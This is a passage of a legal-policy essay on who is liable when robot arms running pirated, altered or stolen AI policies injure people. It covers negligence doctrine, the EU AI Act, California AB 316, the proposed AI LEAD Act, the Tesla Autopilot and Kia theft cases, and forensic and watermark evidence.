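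Copyright and trade secret law protect the policy owner's rights rather than people's physical safety, so copying a policy without permission does not by itself prove that the deployer was negligent towards someone the robot injures. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court reached a similar result even for a licence that concerned safety. A patient sued a chiropractor who had practised medicine without a licence, and the court held that the missing licence did not prove negligence. The patient had to show that the treatment itself lacked proper care and skill.

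In variant C, a qualified engineer has fenced and tested an unlicensed eleventh arm in exactly the same way as the licensed ten. A joint with a hidden crack gives way and the arm falls on the driver. A licensed arm with the same crack would also have fallen, so the missing licence did not contribute to the accident.

If the firm had not copied the policy, it might have left the eleventh arm switched off, and nobody would have been hurt. In that sense the copying led to the injury. But a court also requires that the harm result from the risk that made the conduct careless, and copying a policy does not cause a joint to crack. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), a tree fell on a speeding tram. The tram would not have been under the tree at a lower speed, but its speed did not cause the tree to fall, so the Pennsylvania court did not hold the speed against the driver.

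Piracy matters more in the earlier example, where the policy swings too wide with wet cartons. Suppose the firm installs the owner's correction on the ten licensed arms in March, but not on the eleventh, for fear of exposing the unlicensed copy. In June the eleventh arm picks up a wet carton, swings too wide and breaks the driver's wrist.

The firm was careless to run an arm with a fault it knew about. It could not use the update's failure to install on an unlicensed copy as an excuse, since it could have switched the arm off. The driver still has to show that a careful response would probably have prevented the injury. This is easy to show if the correction stops nine in ten of these swings in tests. If it stops only four in ten, the driver would do better to argue that the firm should have switched the arm off.

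Michigan's appeals court considered a similar issue in *Estate of Clifford Proctor v. Forrest Aggregate, LLC* (2015). The company had received a warning about a machine's bad brakes, but whether inspecting the machine could have prevented the accident was still a question for trial.

### When the integrator supplied a pirated policy

A firm that paid for a genuine policy and unknowingly received a pirated one is in a much better position. It did not choose to cut the arm off from updates, and may have had no reason to suspect that anything was wrong. In *Estate of Reikowsky v. Covenant Med. Ctr., Inc* (2020), a claim over an allegedly dangerous door failed because the evidence did not show that the medical centre had notice of a possible problem. The result did not depend on whether the door had malfunctioned. A robot arm is more obviously dangerous than a door, so a court would probably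 expect the firm to make some checks even without a warning.

Under English law, an occupier can generally rely on a contractor if it was reasonable to hire one and the occupier took reasonable steps to check that the contractor was competent and had done the work properly. In *Haseldine v Daw* (1941), a building owner was not liable for a lift that specialists had repaired badly, because the owner could not be expected to understand lift engineering. But in *Woodward v Mayor of Hastings* (1945), a school was responsible for an icy step that a cleaner had left unsafe, because anyone could see whether a step was icy.

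Most warehouse firms cannot examine the weights of a policy, but they can make several simpler checks:

| Check | What it may reveal | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the policy owner to confirm the licence for this arm | An unlicensed copy, or a licence for another robot | One email |
| Compare the package's hash with one from the owner | An altered or substituted file | A few minutes |
| Confirm that the arm can receive updates | A copy cut off from corrections | A few minutes |
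| Ask for the instructions and the test results for this robot and task | A policy that nobody tested on this body | A few hours' reading |
| Get the integrator's written statement of the policy's source | An integrator who can't or won't say | A clause in the purchase contract |

Contacting the owner directly is the most useful of these checks, because a dishonest integrator can forge documents. An integrator may have fine-tuned the policy with permission, so a different hash does not prove piracy. If the policy was fine-tuned, the firm should find out who tested the new version. The firm cannot reasonably be expected to run a watermark test, because that requires the owner's secret key.

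The deployer is liable for skipping these checks only if that caused the injury. If the pirated file was identical to the genuine one and the owner had never corrected it, calling the owner would have exposed the piracy but not made the arm safer. The call could have prevented the injury if somebody had altered the file, or if the owner would have mentioned a known fault.

The firm loses much of this protection once it receives a warning. If the owner writes that the policy is pirated, a careful firm checks whether the copy is missing any safety corrections and keeps people away from the arm until it knows.

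### Article 26 of the AI Act

The EU has written a set of duties for deployers into Article 26 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems. The version in the European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to:

- use the system according to its instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
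- monitor the system, and suspend it and report if it may present a risk even when used as instructed;
- report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them;
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system in their workplace.

These duties do not depend on having a licence, since the Act defines a deployer as someone using a system under its own authority. A firm with a pirated copy would therefore have to report a serious accident to the company whose system it had copied. Public authorities have an extra duty, similar to a provenance check, not to use a high-risk system that should be in the EU's database but is missing from it.

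However, Article 26 will probably never apply directly to the warehouse arm. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply, and Article 26 is not one of them. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the list of provisions that those requirements must reflect, which covers matters such as risk management, record-keeping and accident reporting by providers, but not Article 26. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

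Article 26 will still apply to some other systems. From 2 December 2027 it will cover high-risk uses such as software that assigns tasks to warehouse staff according to their individual behaviour. From 2 August 2028 it will cover high-risk AI in products that remain under the main part of the Act, including many medical devices, so a hospital with a surgical robot could have duties under Article 26. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

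Workplace law partly fills the gap this leaves for industrial robots. Under the EU's Work Equipment Directive of 2009, employers must have competent people inspect equipment whose safety depends on how it is installed, before its first use and after a move to a new site. If the firm skipped that inspection on the eleventh arm, this would help the driver prove negligence, although the directive mainly protects the firm's own workers. The Commission also proposed rules in 2022 to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew them in 2025.

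### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted by AB 316, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. A deployer sued under California law therefore cannot use the robot's autonomy as a defence.

The section does not make anyone automatically liable. The driver must still prove negligence, and the firm can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

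A rule that bars a firm from escaping liability by saying "The policy chose to swing the arm" may be easy to work around. The firm could instead argue that thousands of hours of testing had never produced such a swing and that no careful company would have expected one. Both arguments would rely on much of the same evidence, but the second fails if the firm did no testing, as it should in a negligence claim.

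Congress might override AB 316. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a draft by Senate negotiators would displace state AI laws, though the effect on AB 316 would depend on the final wording. Federal bills often exempt general injury law, but AB 316 might not qualify because it applies only to AI.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate on 29 September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still in committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

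Section 102 would make a deployer liable as a developer in two situations. The first is when the deployer makes a substantial modification, meaning a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters the system's purpose, function, design or manner of use. A change that only reduces risk does not count. The second is when the deployer intentionally misuses the system, contrary to its intended use, and so causes the harm.

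| Variant | Would the firm be liable as a developer? |
|---|---|
| A: licensed arm | No, though it might have to stand in for an owner that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach |
| B: faster arm | Probably, unless the owner authorised the higher speed or should have expected it |
| C: exact copy | Unclear |
| D: imitation copy | Yes, because it designed and produced the policy |

The firm's liability in Variant C is unclear. It changed nothing in the policy and used it to pick cartons, as the owner intended, so the copying is hard to describe as modification or misuse in the bill's sense. But the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who "produces" a system for their own use, and a court could decide that copying a system counts as producing one. The firm also could not rely on section 102(c), under which a deployer that licenses a system is not liable solely for owning or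 using it.

The bill would change American law less than the table suggests. Its strict liability rule covers a system that was defective "at the time of sale or distribution", so the firm could argue that the rule does not apply to a company that only uses its arms. If that argument succeeded, the driver would be left with the bill's negligence claims. A court would also have to dismiss a deployer from the federal claim if a solvent developer was in the case and the deployer had neither modified nor misused the system. An ordinary negligence claim under state law would probably survive, because the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict.

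Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have since introduced a bill on AI agents that hack computer systems, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley planned to make users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. Because the bill is aimed at hacking, it would do little for a driver with a broken wrist.

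### Why an employee usually cannot sue the employer

The driver can sue the warehouse firm partly because the firm does not employ the driver. If the arm had hit one of the firm's own packers, American workers' compensation law would usually prevent a negligence claim against the firm. Tyson & Mendes' *California Federal Court Dismisses Wife’s COVID-19 Civil Suit Against Husband’s Employer* describes the bargain behind this rule, in which the employer pays benefits whether or not it was careless and the employee generally cannot sue it.

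Workers' compensation pays without a trial but doesn't cover the whole loss. Dolan (2018), in *What Rights Do Workers Have When They Get Hurt On The Job?*, explains that California pays two-thirds of gross wages up to a maximum, which was $1,215.27 a week for total disability in 2018. A packer earning $2,400 a week who missed 12 weeks that year would have lost $28,800 in wages and received about $14,600. Workers' compensation also covers medical treatment, but it pays nothing for pain and suffering. The packer therefore has good reason to look for someone else to sue, such as the robot maker, the integrator or the policy owner.

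In July 2015, a robot killed Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at a Michigan car parts factory. Food Manufacturing's *Widower Sues Equipment Manufacturers* reports that the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, found that her employer had not been using lockout, a procedure that keeps machines switched off during maintenance. OSHA fined the employer $7,000. But Holbrook's husband sued five other companies involved with the robots, according to Nextgov's *A Rogue Robot is Blamed For Human Colleague's Gruesome Death* (2017).

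Suing suppliers can be slow and uncertain. Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* records that one robot maker left the case in 2019 because none of its machines had been involved. Another defendant, Flex-N-Gate, was related to the employer and argued that the compensation law protected it too. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan rejected that argument at first, but in September 2021 it dismissed the negligence claims against Flex-N-Gate under state law.

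Some employees sue both the employer and the supplier. Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, is seeking $51 million from Tesla and the robot maker Fanuc over an injury at Tesla's Fremont factory in July 2023. He alleges, according to Manufacturing Dive, that Tesla had moved the robot to an area not designated for such equipment. That would be good evidence of carelessness in an ordinary negligence case, but Tesla responded that workers' compensation was his only remedy against the company.

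The exceptions are narrow. Most states let employees sue over deliberate harm, and Ohio courts presume that an employer intended to injure a worker if it deliberately removed an equipment safety guard. It is uncertain whether a software speed limit would count as a guard. California also allows some claims against an employer that manufactured the defective product, but only if the employer first transferred the product to an independent third party, which then provided it to the employee. The firm in variant D trained the imitation policy for its own arms, so its packers could not use that exception.

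Workers' compensation can protect the company that made the dangerous decision from a lawsuit. If a firm pirates a robot policy, skips a safety correction and injures its own packer, the packer may be able to sue the policy's owner but not the firm, even though the owner earned nothing from the copy and did not know it existed.

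## Whether the owner answers for harm done with a stolen or misused policy

A packer who can sue only the policy owner has to explain why the owner should pay for something the warehouse firm did. The delivery driver has the same problem if the firm is insolvent. If the policy was faulty, the rules on defects may be enough to hold the owner liable. If it worked as the owner intended, the packer or driver can argue only that the owner should have made it safer against foreseeable misuse or guarded it better against theft.

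### What each claim has to establish

Variant B, in which the firm sped up a licensed arm, is a case of misuse. As an example of theft, suppose somebody takes the picking policy from the owner's server and sells it to a second warehouse, where an arm running it breaks a driver's wrist.

| The driver has to show that | Misuse | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| The owner could foresee the harm | Customers were likely to speed up the arm | Somebody was likely to take the policy, and people were likely to get hurt as a result |
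| A reasonable precaution existed | The package could have detected the extra speed and stopped | The owner could have secured its server better |
| The precaution would have prevented the injury | The arm would have stopped before the driver came near | The second warehouse would not have used something equally dangerous |
| The wrongdoer's choice does not excuse the owner | The firm chose to speed up the arm | The thief chose to steal, and the warehouse chose to run the policy |

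The misuse claim is fairly strong on the first three points. Faster picking saves money, so an owner can expect customers to try to speed up the arm. The owner can take a precaution if the package receives the arm's joint angles. The package can then stop the arm when, for example, it has commanded 0.40 radians per second but the joint is turning at 0.80. The firm could send the package false angles, but the policy would then misjudge where the gripper was. An owner that publishes its weights does not have this option, because anyone can delete the check.

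The theft claim is weaker. People usually steal software for its value, so an owner may foresee a theft without foreseeing an injury. Better security also might not have prevented the driver's injury, because a warehouse that could not buy the stolen policy might have used a free one, such as π0, with the same result.

Both claims face the objection that the owner only created an opportunity, and that whoever freely and deliberately exploited it is responsible for the harm. In *Moshi v. Kia America, Inc* (2025), a car-theft case, two judges on the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit relied on a rule from the Restatement (Second) of Torts that limits this objection. Under the rule, another person's crime does not prevent the defendant from being liable if the risk of such a crime is one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a company that fits a faulty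 lock cannot avoid liability by blaming the burglar, because the lock was meant to keep burglars out.

The objection still holds when the wrong is of a different kind. If the warehouse manager used the faster arm to attack somebody, the owner could reply that a speed check is meant to prevent accidents.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known recent verdict on foreseeable misuse concerns Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who was standing beside the SUV.

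The claimants argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and should have stopped drivers from using it on roads it was not designed for. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

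Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. The Chamber and other business groups object that the verdict would require manufacturers to add safety features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishment is unjustified because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. This argument counts against the $200 million in punitive damages but does little to show that Tesla should pay no compensation, since a company can be partly responsible for an accident that was mostly someone else's fault.

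Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment against Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that if the court refuses, the three states want it to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would be about $128 million, counting only Tesla's share of the compensation.

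A jury's verdict does not bind other courts, though a ruling on the appeal could influence them. The case still shows that a jury may hold a company partly responsible for a user's carelessness when the company could have used software to limit how its product was used. An owner that advertises a VLA as able to handle any object and lets it accept any instruction runs a similar risk if a warehouse uses it to pick up bottles of drain cleaner.

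The Tesla case fits Variant B less well. McGee used the car as Tesla had sold it, while the warehouse firm altered the arm's behaviour, and American courts are often reluctant to hold a maker liable for a customer's alterations. Tesla also built the whole car, including the sensors that check on the driver, whereas a policy owner may control only the package. The owner can also reasonably expect a business with a professional integrator to take more care than an ordinary motorist. These differences would probably reduce the owner's share of the blame, but the owner could still bear some if it knew that customers were speeding up their arms and a simple check would have stopped them.

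### Cars that were easy to steal

The closest precedents for the theft claim involve Kia and Hyundai. Between 2011 and 2021 the two companies made millions of cars for the US market without engine immobilisers, which prevent a car from starting without the right key. According to the complaints in *Moshi*, an immobiliser cost about $170, and by 2015, 96 per cent of other manufacturers' cars had one, compared with 26 per cent of Kias and Hyundais. A thief with a USB cable could take an unprotected car in under 90 seconds, and in 2022 a video showing how to do it spread widely among teenagers.

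A 15-year-old fleeing from the police in a stolen Kia killed Matthew Moshi, and a 16-year-old in a stolen Hyundai seriously injured Donald Strench. A trial judge dismissed the claims against the carmakers, relying on Ohio cases about people who left their keys in the ignition. In those cases, the Ohio Supreme Court had refused to hold car owners liable for a thief's bad driving.

In September 2025 the Sixth Circuit voted two to one to revive the claims over the cars' design and the lack of warnings. The majority reasoned that a manufacturer has to know more about its product's dangers than an ordinary owner does. When US regulators adopted an anti-theft standard in 1968, they cited evidence that 18.2 per cent of stolen cars had been in accidents. A jury could therefore find that the carmakers should have expected crashes as well as thefts. The majority gave the viral video no weight on the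 design claims, because the companies had built the cars years before it appeared.

Judge Eric Murphy, dissenting, asked how a thief's actions could relieve the car's owner of responsibility but not its manufacturer, when the owner was closer to the accident. An Ohio court had also excused a construction company after a thief used its unsecured bulldozer to destroy a house. The majority responded with another bulldozer case, cited with approval by the Ohio Supreme Court, where a company was liable because earlier incidents had warned it of the risk. Murphy also asked whether the carmakers would next have to compensate banks for robberies committed with stolen cars. Under the Restatement rule they probably would not, because the 1968 standard was concerned with crashes. Murphy's broader point, that Ohio's own courts or legislature should decide on such a large change, is harder to answer.

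The decision lets the claims proceed but does not find the carmakers liable, and other courts have been less receptive to such claims. *Kia Stolen Car Lawsuit Dismissed in Angela Fox Crash* describes a similar suit that failed after Kia argued that the theft and the thief's reckless driving broke the chain of causation. The law firm Horvitz & Levy (2025) reports that a California appeals court reaffirmed in October 2025 that a vehicle's owner is not responsible for a thief's accident. That case involved a rental car stolen from a body shop, so it concerned people who had failed to secure a car rather than a manufacturer.

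Cities also sued to recover what the thefts had cost them. In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit allowed negligence claims under Wisconsin and Ohio law to proceed in *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc* (2025). It held that the carmakers owed a duty of ordinary care in designing their cars, even without a special relationship to the cities. But eight days earlier, the trial court had ruled that Ohio's product liability statute barred the Ohio cities' claims, according to *Ohio Law Bars Cities' Negligence Claims Against Hyundai, Kia* (Patti, 2025). Midpage's case summary *In Re* (2025) adds that the trial judge let those cities try again with claims for harm specific to them.

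New York law remained unsettled. In a separate order, *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America* (2025), the appeals court asked New York's highest court whether the carmakers owed the cities a duty of care. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as settled on 3 April 2026, apparently before that court answered.

The carmakers' largest known costs came from settlements. Carrier Management (2023) reports a settlement with car owners that was valued at $200 million and covered more than nine million vehicles. In December 2025 the companies also settled with 35 states and the District of Columbia for $9 million (Kelley Drye, *AGs Settle Two Car Manufacturer Multistates at the End of 2025*). They agreed to fit immobilisers in all future US cars and to offer owners of existing cars a free hardware fix (Wisconsin Department of Justice, *AG Kaul Announces Multistate Settlement with Hyundai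 and Kia*, 2025). The carmakers estimate that the fix could cost over $500 million (Minnesota Attorney General, *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia*, 2025). A settlement does not decide whether a carmaker must compensate someone whom a thief runs over.

### How a stolen policy differs from a stolen car

A stolen car is dangerous largely because of its driver, who may be a 15-year-old fleeing the police. A copied policy controls the arm as well as the original does, and no figure comparable to the 18.2 per cent shows how often an untested installation or a missing correction leads to an injury. An owner could therefore argue much more plausibly than Kia that it expected a theft to cost it money but not to injure anyone.

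The precautions also differ. If a serious crash costs its victims $1 million, a $170 immobiliser is worth fitting if it prevents one such crash for about every 5,900 cars. Nobody can yet do this calculation for a hardware-bound key. Kia and Hyundai had also left out a device that nearly all their competitors fitted, whereas robot owners have no established practice to be compared with.

In variant C, the thief is the owner's customer, and the stolen policy is an extra copy the owner never sold. The driver may therefore have trouble bringing a product liability claim at all, and the EU's exemption for products never placed on the market raises a similar difficulty.

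Unlike a car thief, who has only the one car, someone who steals a policy's weights can supply any number of warehouses. This difference favours the driver, because a single lapse in security could contribute to many injuries, which justifies spending more to prevent it. Robot policies also have no standard comparable to the federal anti-theft standard for cars, so the driver avoids an argument that persuaded Judge Bridget Bade, who dissented in the cities' case. Bade thought the car standard deliberately left carmakers free to choose how to comply, and so overrode state-law claims that would have required immobilisers.

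If the weights were stolen from the owner's server, the owner resembles both a motorist who left the keys in the car and a manufacturer with expert knowledge of its product. Under the Sixth Circuit majority's approach, liability would depend on what the owner knew, or should have known, about the danger. Under Murphy's approach, the owner would probably not be liable for harm that followed the theft.

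In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ramakrishnan counts the storage and transmission of weights among the areas where product liability has limited reach, and prefers negligence as the main basis for governing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's leading AI systems. Negligence suits stolen weights better because it does not depend on a sale. An owner that ignored reports of intruders on its server could be careless even if it had never released the policy.

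### Calo's case for immunity

Calo worried in 2011 that fear of lawsuits would make companies abandon open robots. He argued that personal computers succeeded partly because anyone could write programs for them, and he expected robots to develop faster if they, too, were open to other people's software and parts. Consumer demand had already led Sony to open up its robot dog, AIBO, and had led iRobot to sell a programmable robot based on its vacuum cleaner.

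Computer makers faced little liability for what their customers did. Courts generally rejected claims for purely financial losses, and users came to accept that software has glitches. But robots can cause physical injuries, and when a general-purpose robot does, a jury may struggle to tell whether the fault was in the hardware, someone else's program or the user's instructions. Calo feared that manufacturers and investors, unsure who would be liable, would retreat to single-purpose machines, and that the United States would fall behind countries where suing is harder.

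Calo proposed that Congress protect makers and distributors of open robots from suits over what consumers do with them, much as existing laws protect gun manufacturers from suits over shootings and website operators from suits over what users post. The immunity would be selective and would give the industry time to develop standards or other solutions. Calo also suggested insuring individual robots, with premiums based on how much harm each could do.

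The gun law shows what "selective" might mean. One of its stated purposes is to bar lawsuits over harm caused solely by criminal or unlawful misuse when the product worked as intended. A similar law for robots might protect an owner whose customer put a weapon on a robot dog, but not an owner whose policy swung a robot arm at a bystander during ordinary work. Variant B would be disputed because speeding up a robot arm may breach a licence without being a crime.

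Calo's immunity might also protect the wrong company in the warehouse case. It covers robotic platforms (a processor, sensors and moving parts) for personal and service use, including by businesses, but not for manufacturing. The maker of a general-purpose arm might qualify, but the policy owner, which supplies software to run on that arm, probably would not. Injured people who could no longer sue the arm's maker would then have more reason to sue the policy owner.

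Later events have weakened Calo's prediction about investment. Physical Intelligence and NVIDIA both published the weights of general-purpose robot policies without any such immunity. This is only moderate evidence against Calo, since no court has yet ordered the publisher of an open policy to pay a large sum. A more basic objection is that immunity removes a reason to take cheap precautions. For example, an owner who would not be liable for variant B has less reason to add a check on the arm's speed.

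In the 2016 book *Robot Law*, Diana Marina Cooper proposed an alternative, a "sufficiently and selectively open" licence that leaves a robot open to most development but forbids dangerous uses. It would let an owner withdraw permission from a customer who armed a robot, and could require that customer to cover the owner's losses.

But like NVIDIA's licences, it would not affect an injured driver's claim, and an insolvent customer could not keep a promise to cover losses. A clause against speeding up the arm may help the driver by showing that the owner foresaw that misuse. Licences can therefore move some of the cost from owners to careless customers, but they do not replace safer design.

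### When everyone took care

Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi, who study the economics of liability, proposed a different rule in 2022, called manufacturer residual liability. Under this rule, a careless operator or victim bears the loss their carelessness caused. If both took reasonable care and the robot still hurt someone, the manufacturer pays.

Suppose that in variant A the firm followed its instructions and the driver stood behind the line, but the arm swung out anyway. If the driver can claim only in negligence, the policy owner has little financial reason to prevent such accidents. If these accidents cost injured people $900,000 in total and a $500,000 redesign would prevent them all, the residual rule gives the owner a reason to pay for the redesign. The firm still has a reason to maintain its fences because it remains liable for its own carelessness. Guerra, Parisi and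 Pi also expect that makers of safer robots can charge less because they will have fewer accidents to pay for.

The rule works less well for unauthorised copies. Suppose unavoidable accidents cost an average of $2,000 over an arm's life. An owner with 1,000 licensed arms expects to pay $2 million, and can recover it by adding $2,000 to each licence. If another 500 arms run copies and the owner has to pay for their accidents too, the expected cost rises to $3 million, and each honest customer has to pay an added $3,000 instead of $2,000. It would be fairer to treat a firm that copies a policy as the manufacturer of the copy, so that the firm bears the cost of these accidents itself. That would not help an injured person if the firm had no money or insurance.

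The proposal also leaves open which manufacturer should pay when one company made the arm and another trained the policy. The proposal changes little for misuse, because the firm in variant B was careless and would bear the loss.

### Reasons not to look

An owner that expects lawsuits may decide it is safer not to know about some dangers. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This is particularly harmful in AI, because the public relies on developers to discover many of those risks.

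Suppose the policy owner tests what happens when customers double the arm's commands, and records that the arm hits a dummy in one trial out of fifty. The test makes people safer if the owner then adds a speed check, but if the owner decides the check is too expensive, the next injured driver can use the report as strong evidence against it. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against the test. The plaintiffs in *Moshi* used the carmakers' knowledge in this way, citing earlier filings with regulators in which Kia and Hyundai had praised immobilisers.

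The law partly corrects for this by holding a company responsible for what it should have known as well as what it knew. Under Ohio law, for instance, a manufacturer must be an expert in its own product and test for possible hazards. This standard works better for familiar dangers than for new ones. It is common knowledge that faster machines are harder to stop, but a court may struggle to say what tests a careful owner would have run on a policy that can accept almost any instruction.

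Ramakrishnan does not conclude that courts should abandon liability, and one of the article's proposals would make claims easier. If a model clearly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect, a jury could consider the claim without further evidence of carelessness. That would help the driver in variant A, though probably not where the firm had altered the arm. To address concealed risks, Ramakrishnan wants regulation before release, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate properly. An owner could then not protect itself by skipping the test, because the test would be required.

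### The power to switch a policy off

Many owners of hosted or connected policies can stop a customer's robot remotely, which Kia could not do with its cars. That ability alone may not be enough to make an owner liable for failing to stop a robot, because the owner may not know that a particular arm is dangerous, and a sudden stop can itself make the arm drop a carton on somebody.

American law imposes fairly few duties on a manufacturer after a sale. Under the Restatement (Third), a seller may have to warn customers if it knows or should know of a substantial risk and can reach the people affected. It is generally liable over a recall only if it fails to carry out one the government ordered, or starts one voluntarily and does it carelessly. Courthouse News' *Widow wants Kia liable for husband's fatal collision with stolen car* (2025) reports that Judge Murphy asked about the lack of a recall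 at the hearing in *Moshi*. The carmakers' lawyer, Jonathan Schneller, replied that Ohio law imposes no liability for conduct after a sale. He overstated the rule, because Ohio's statute covers some warnings after sale, but his answer is close to the general rule on recalls.

That rule developed for products that are expensive to retrieve. Hyundai and Kia may have to spend over $500 million on hardware, while a policy owner can send a stop command for almost nothing. This low cost is a good reason to expect more of an owner that knows about a specific danger. Suppose the package reports that an arm is moving at twice its commanded speed. A careful owner would call the firm and, if the firm did nothing, have the arm put down its load and stop. An owner that left the arm running for a month would have little excuse if the arm then hit the driver. If the owner knew only that the firm had missed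 a payment, it would have no safety reason to intervene.

Making owners liable simply because they can control a policy remotely would create a bad incentive. They could avoid liability by leaving out the remote connection, or by publishing the weights and giving up control altogether. Some would keep the connection to collect their fees but might stop reading the safety reports that came through it. A better rule would hold an owner to what a careful company would have noticed in the reports it already receives. The EU's rule on missing safety updates already goes further in one respect.

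None of this would reach the eleventh arm in variant C if its copy ran offline.

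## Proving what caused the harm and dividing the loss

The delivery driver may have a valid legal claim and still lose for lack of evidence. Someone has to establish which policy moved the arm, whether anyone had altered it, and whether the policy, the arm's body or the workplace caused the injury. If more than one company is liable, they and their insurers then have to divide the loss.

### Reconstructing the accident

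With complete logs, an investigator can follow a movement from the policy to the joint. If one of the arm's joints normally turns at 0.40 radians per second at a given point in a pick, the investigator can infer the likely cause of the accident from where a different value first appears in the logs.

| Package returned | Motors received | Joint turned at | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Somebody scaled up the commands outside the package, as in variant B |
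| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | A motor or its controller was faulty |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | The policy computed a bad movement, perhaps from misleading images |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | The arm moved as usual, and the driver was able to stand too close |

If the package itself returned 0.80, the investigator can feed the recorded images to an untouched copy of the licensed policy. An output near 0.40 suggests somebody retrained the arm's copy. If the untouched copy also returns 0.80, the original policy responds badly to those images, possibly because the firm mounted the camera too low. If the policy is a VLA, the investigator has to repeat the test many times because its commands vary.

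An alteration affects the claim only if it contributed to the harm. In the earlier example, the arm needed 17.5 centimetres to stop at its original speed and 40 centimetres at twice that speed. Suppose the gripper was 30 centimetres from the driver's wrist when the safety system detected the driver. The arm would have stopped in time at its original speed, so the extra speed caused the injury. If the gripper was only 10 centimetres away, it would have hit the wrist at either speed, and the driver could blame the change only for making the blow harder.

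### Who controls the evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | Who controls it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs on the arm and its computer | Commands, joint speeds and stops | Usually the deployer | Damage, deletion or editing |
| Software versions and hashes | Whether the files match the licensed package | The deployer has the files, and the owner has the reference copy | They describe the computer at the time of inspection, which may be weeks after the accident |
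| The owner's server records | Which packages reported in, and which updates they received | The policy owner | They omit copies that run offline |
| Video | How the arm moved and where the driver stood | Whoever owns the camera | A blocked view, or footage the system has recorded over |
| A watermark match | The policy's probable origin | The policy owner, who holds the key | False matches and missed marks |

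Amir and colleagues argue that investigators should not rely on onboard logs alone, because an accident can destroy them and someone may tamper with them to escape responsibility or support a fraudulent claim. They suggest checking the policy against outside recordings, such as traffic camera footage, which are harder to tamper with. This works better for a road crash than for the warehouse, because the firm there owns both the camera and the arm.

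The owner is not neutral either, since it may be a defendant and it alone holds the watermark key and the original model. A court could have an independent expert run the test under a confidentiality order, so the driver does not have to take the owner's result on trust.

The driver's lawyer should write to the firm immediately and ask it to preserve the computer, the logs and the footage. If the firm deletes the logs or footage anyway, an American federal court can tell the jury to assume that the lost electronic records were unfavourable to the firm, but only if the firm meant to keep them from the other side. Routine overwriting after thirty days, before anyone had threatened a claim, would not normally show that intent.

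### How much a watermark match proves

Suppose the owner of a robot policy tests 2,000 robots whose operators have no licence for it. Five run pirated copies, and the rest run unrelated policies. The test detects all five but also flags some of the others.

| False positive rate | Innocent robots flagged | All robots flagged | Share of flagged robots that are pirated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | About 48 | About 53 | 9% |
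| 1% | About 20 | About 25 | 20% |
| 0.1% | About 2 | About 7 | 71% |

So a test with a 1 per cent false positive rate can be wrong about four in five of the operators it implicates. The 2.4 per cent row shows the effect of the excess false positives that Liu and colleagues found in one setting.

The same match is much stronger evidence against a firm that was already under suspicion. The rule is

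odds after the match = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false positive rate)

For a robot picked at random from the 2,000, the odds of piracy before the test are 5 to 1,995, or 1 to 399. A match at a 1 per cent false positive rate multiplies those odds by 100, to roughly 1 to 4. Suppose instead that a former employee has described the copying, and the investigator puts the chance of piracy at one in five before the test. Those odds are 1 to 4, and a match makes them 25 to 1, a probability of about 96 per cent. The employee's account must be independent of the test, or the investigator will count the same evidence twice.

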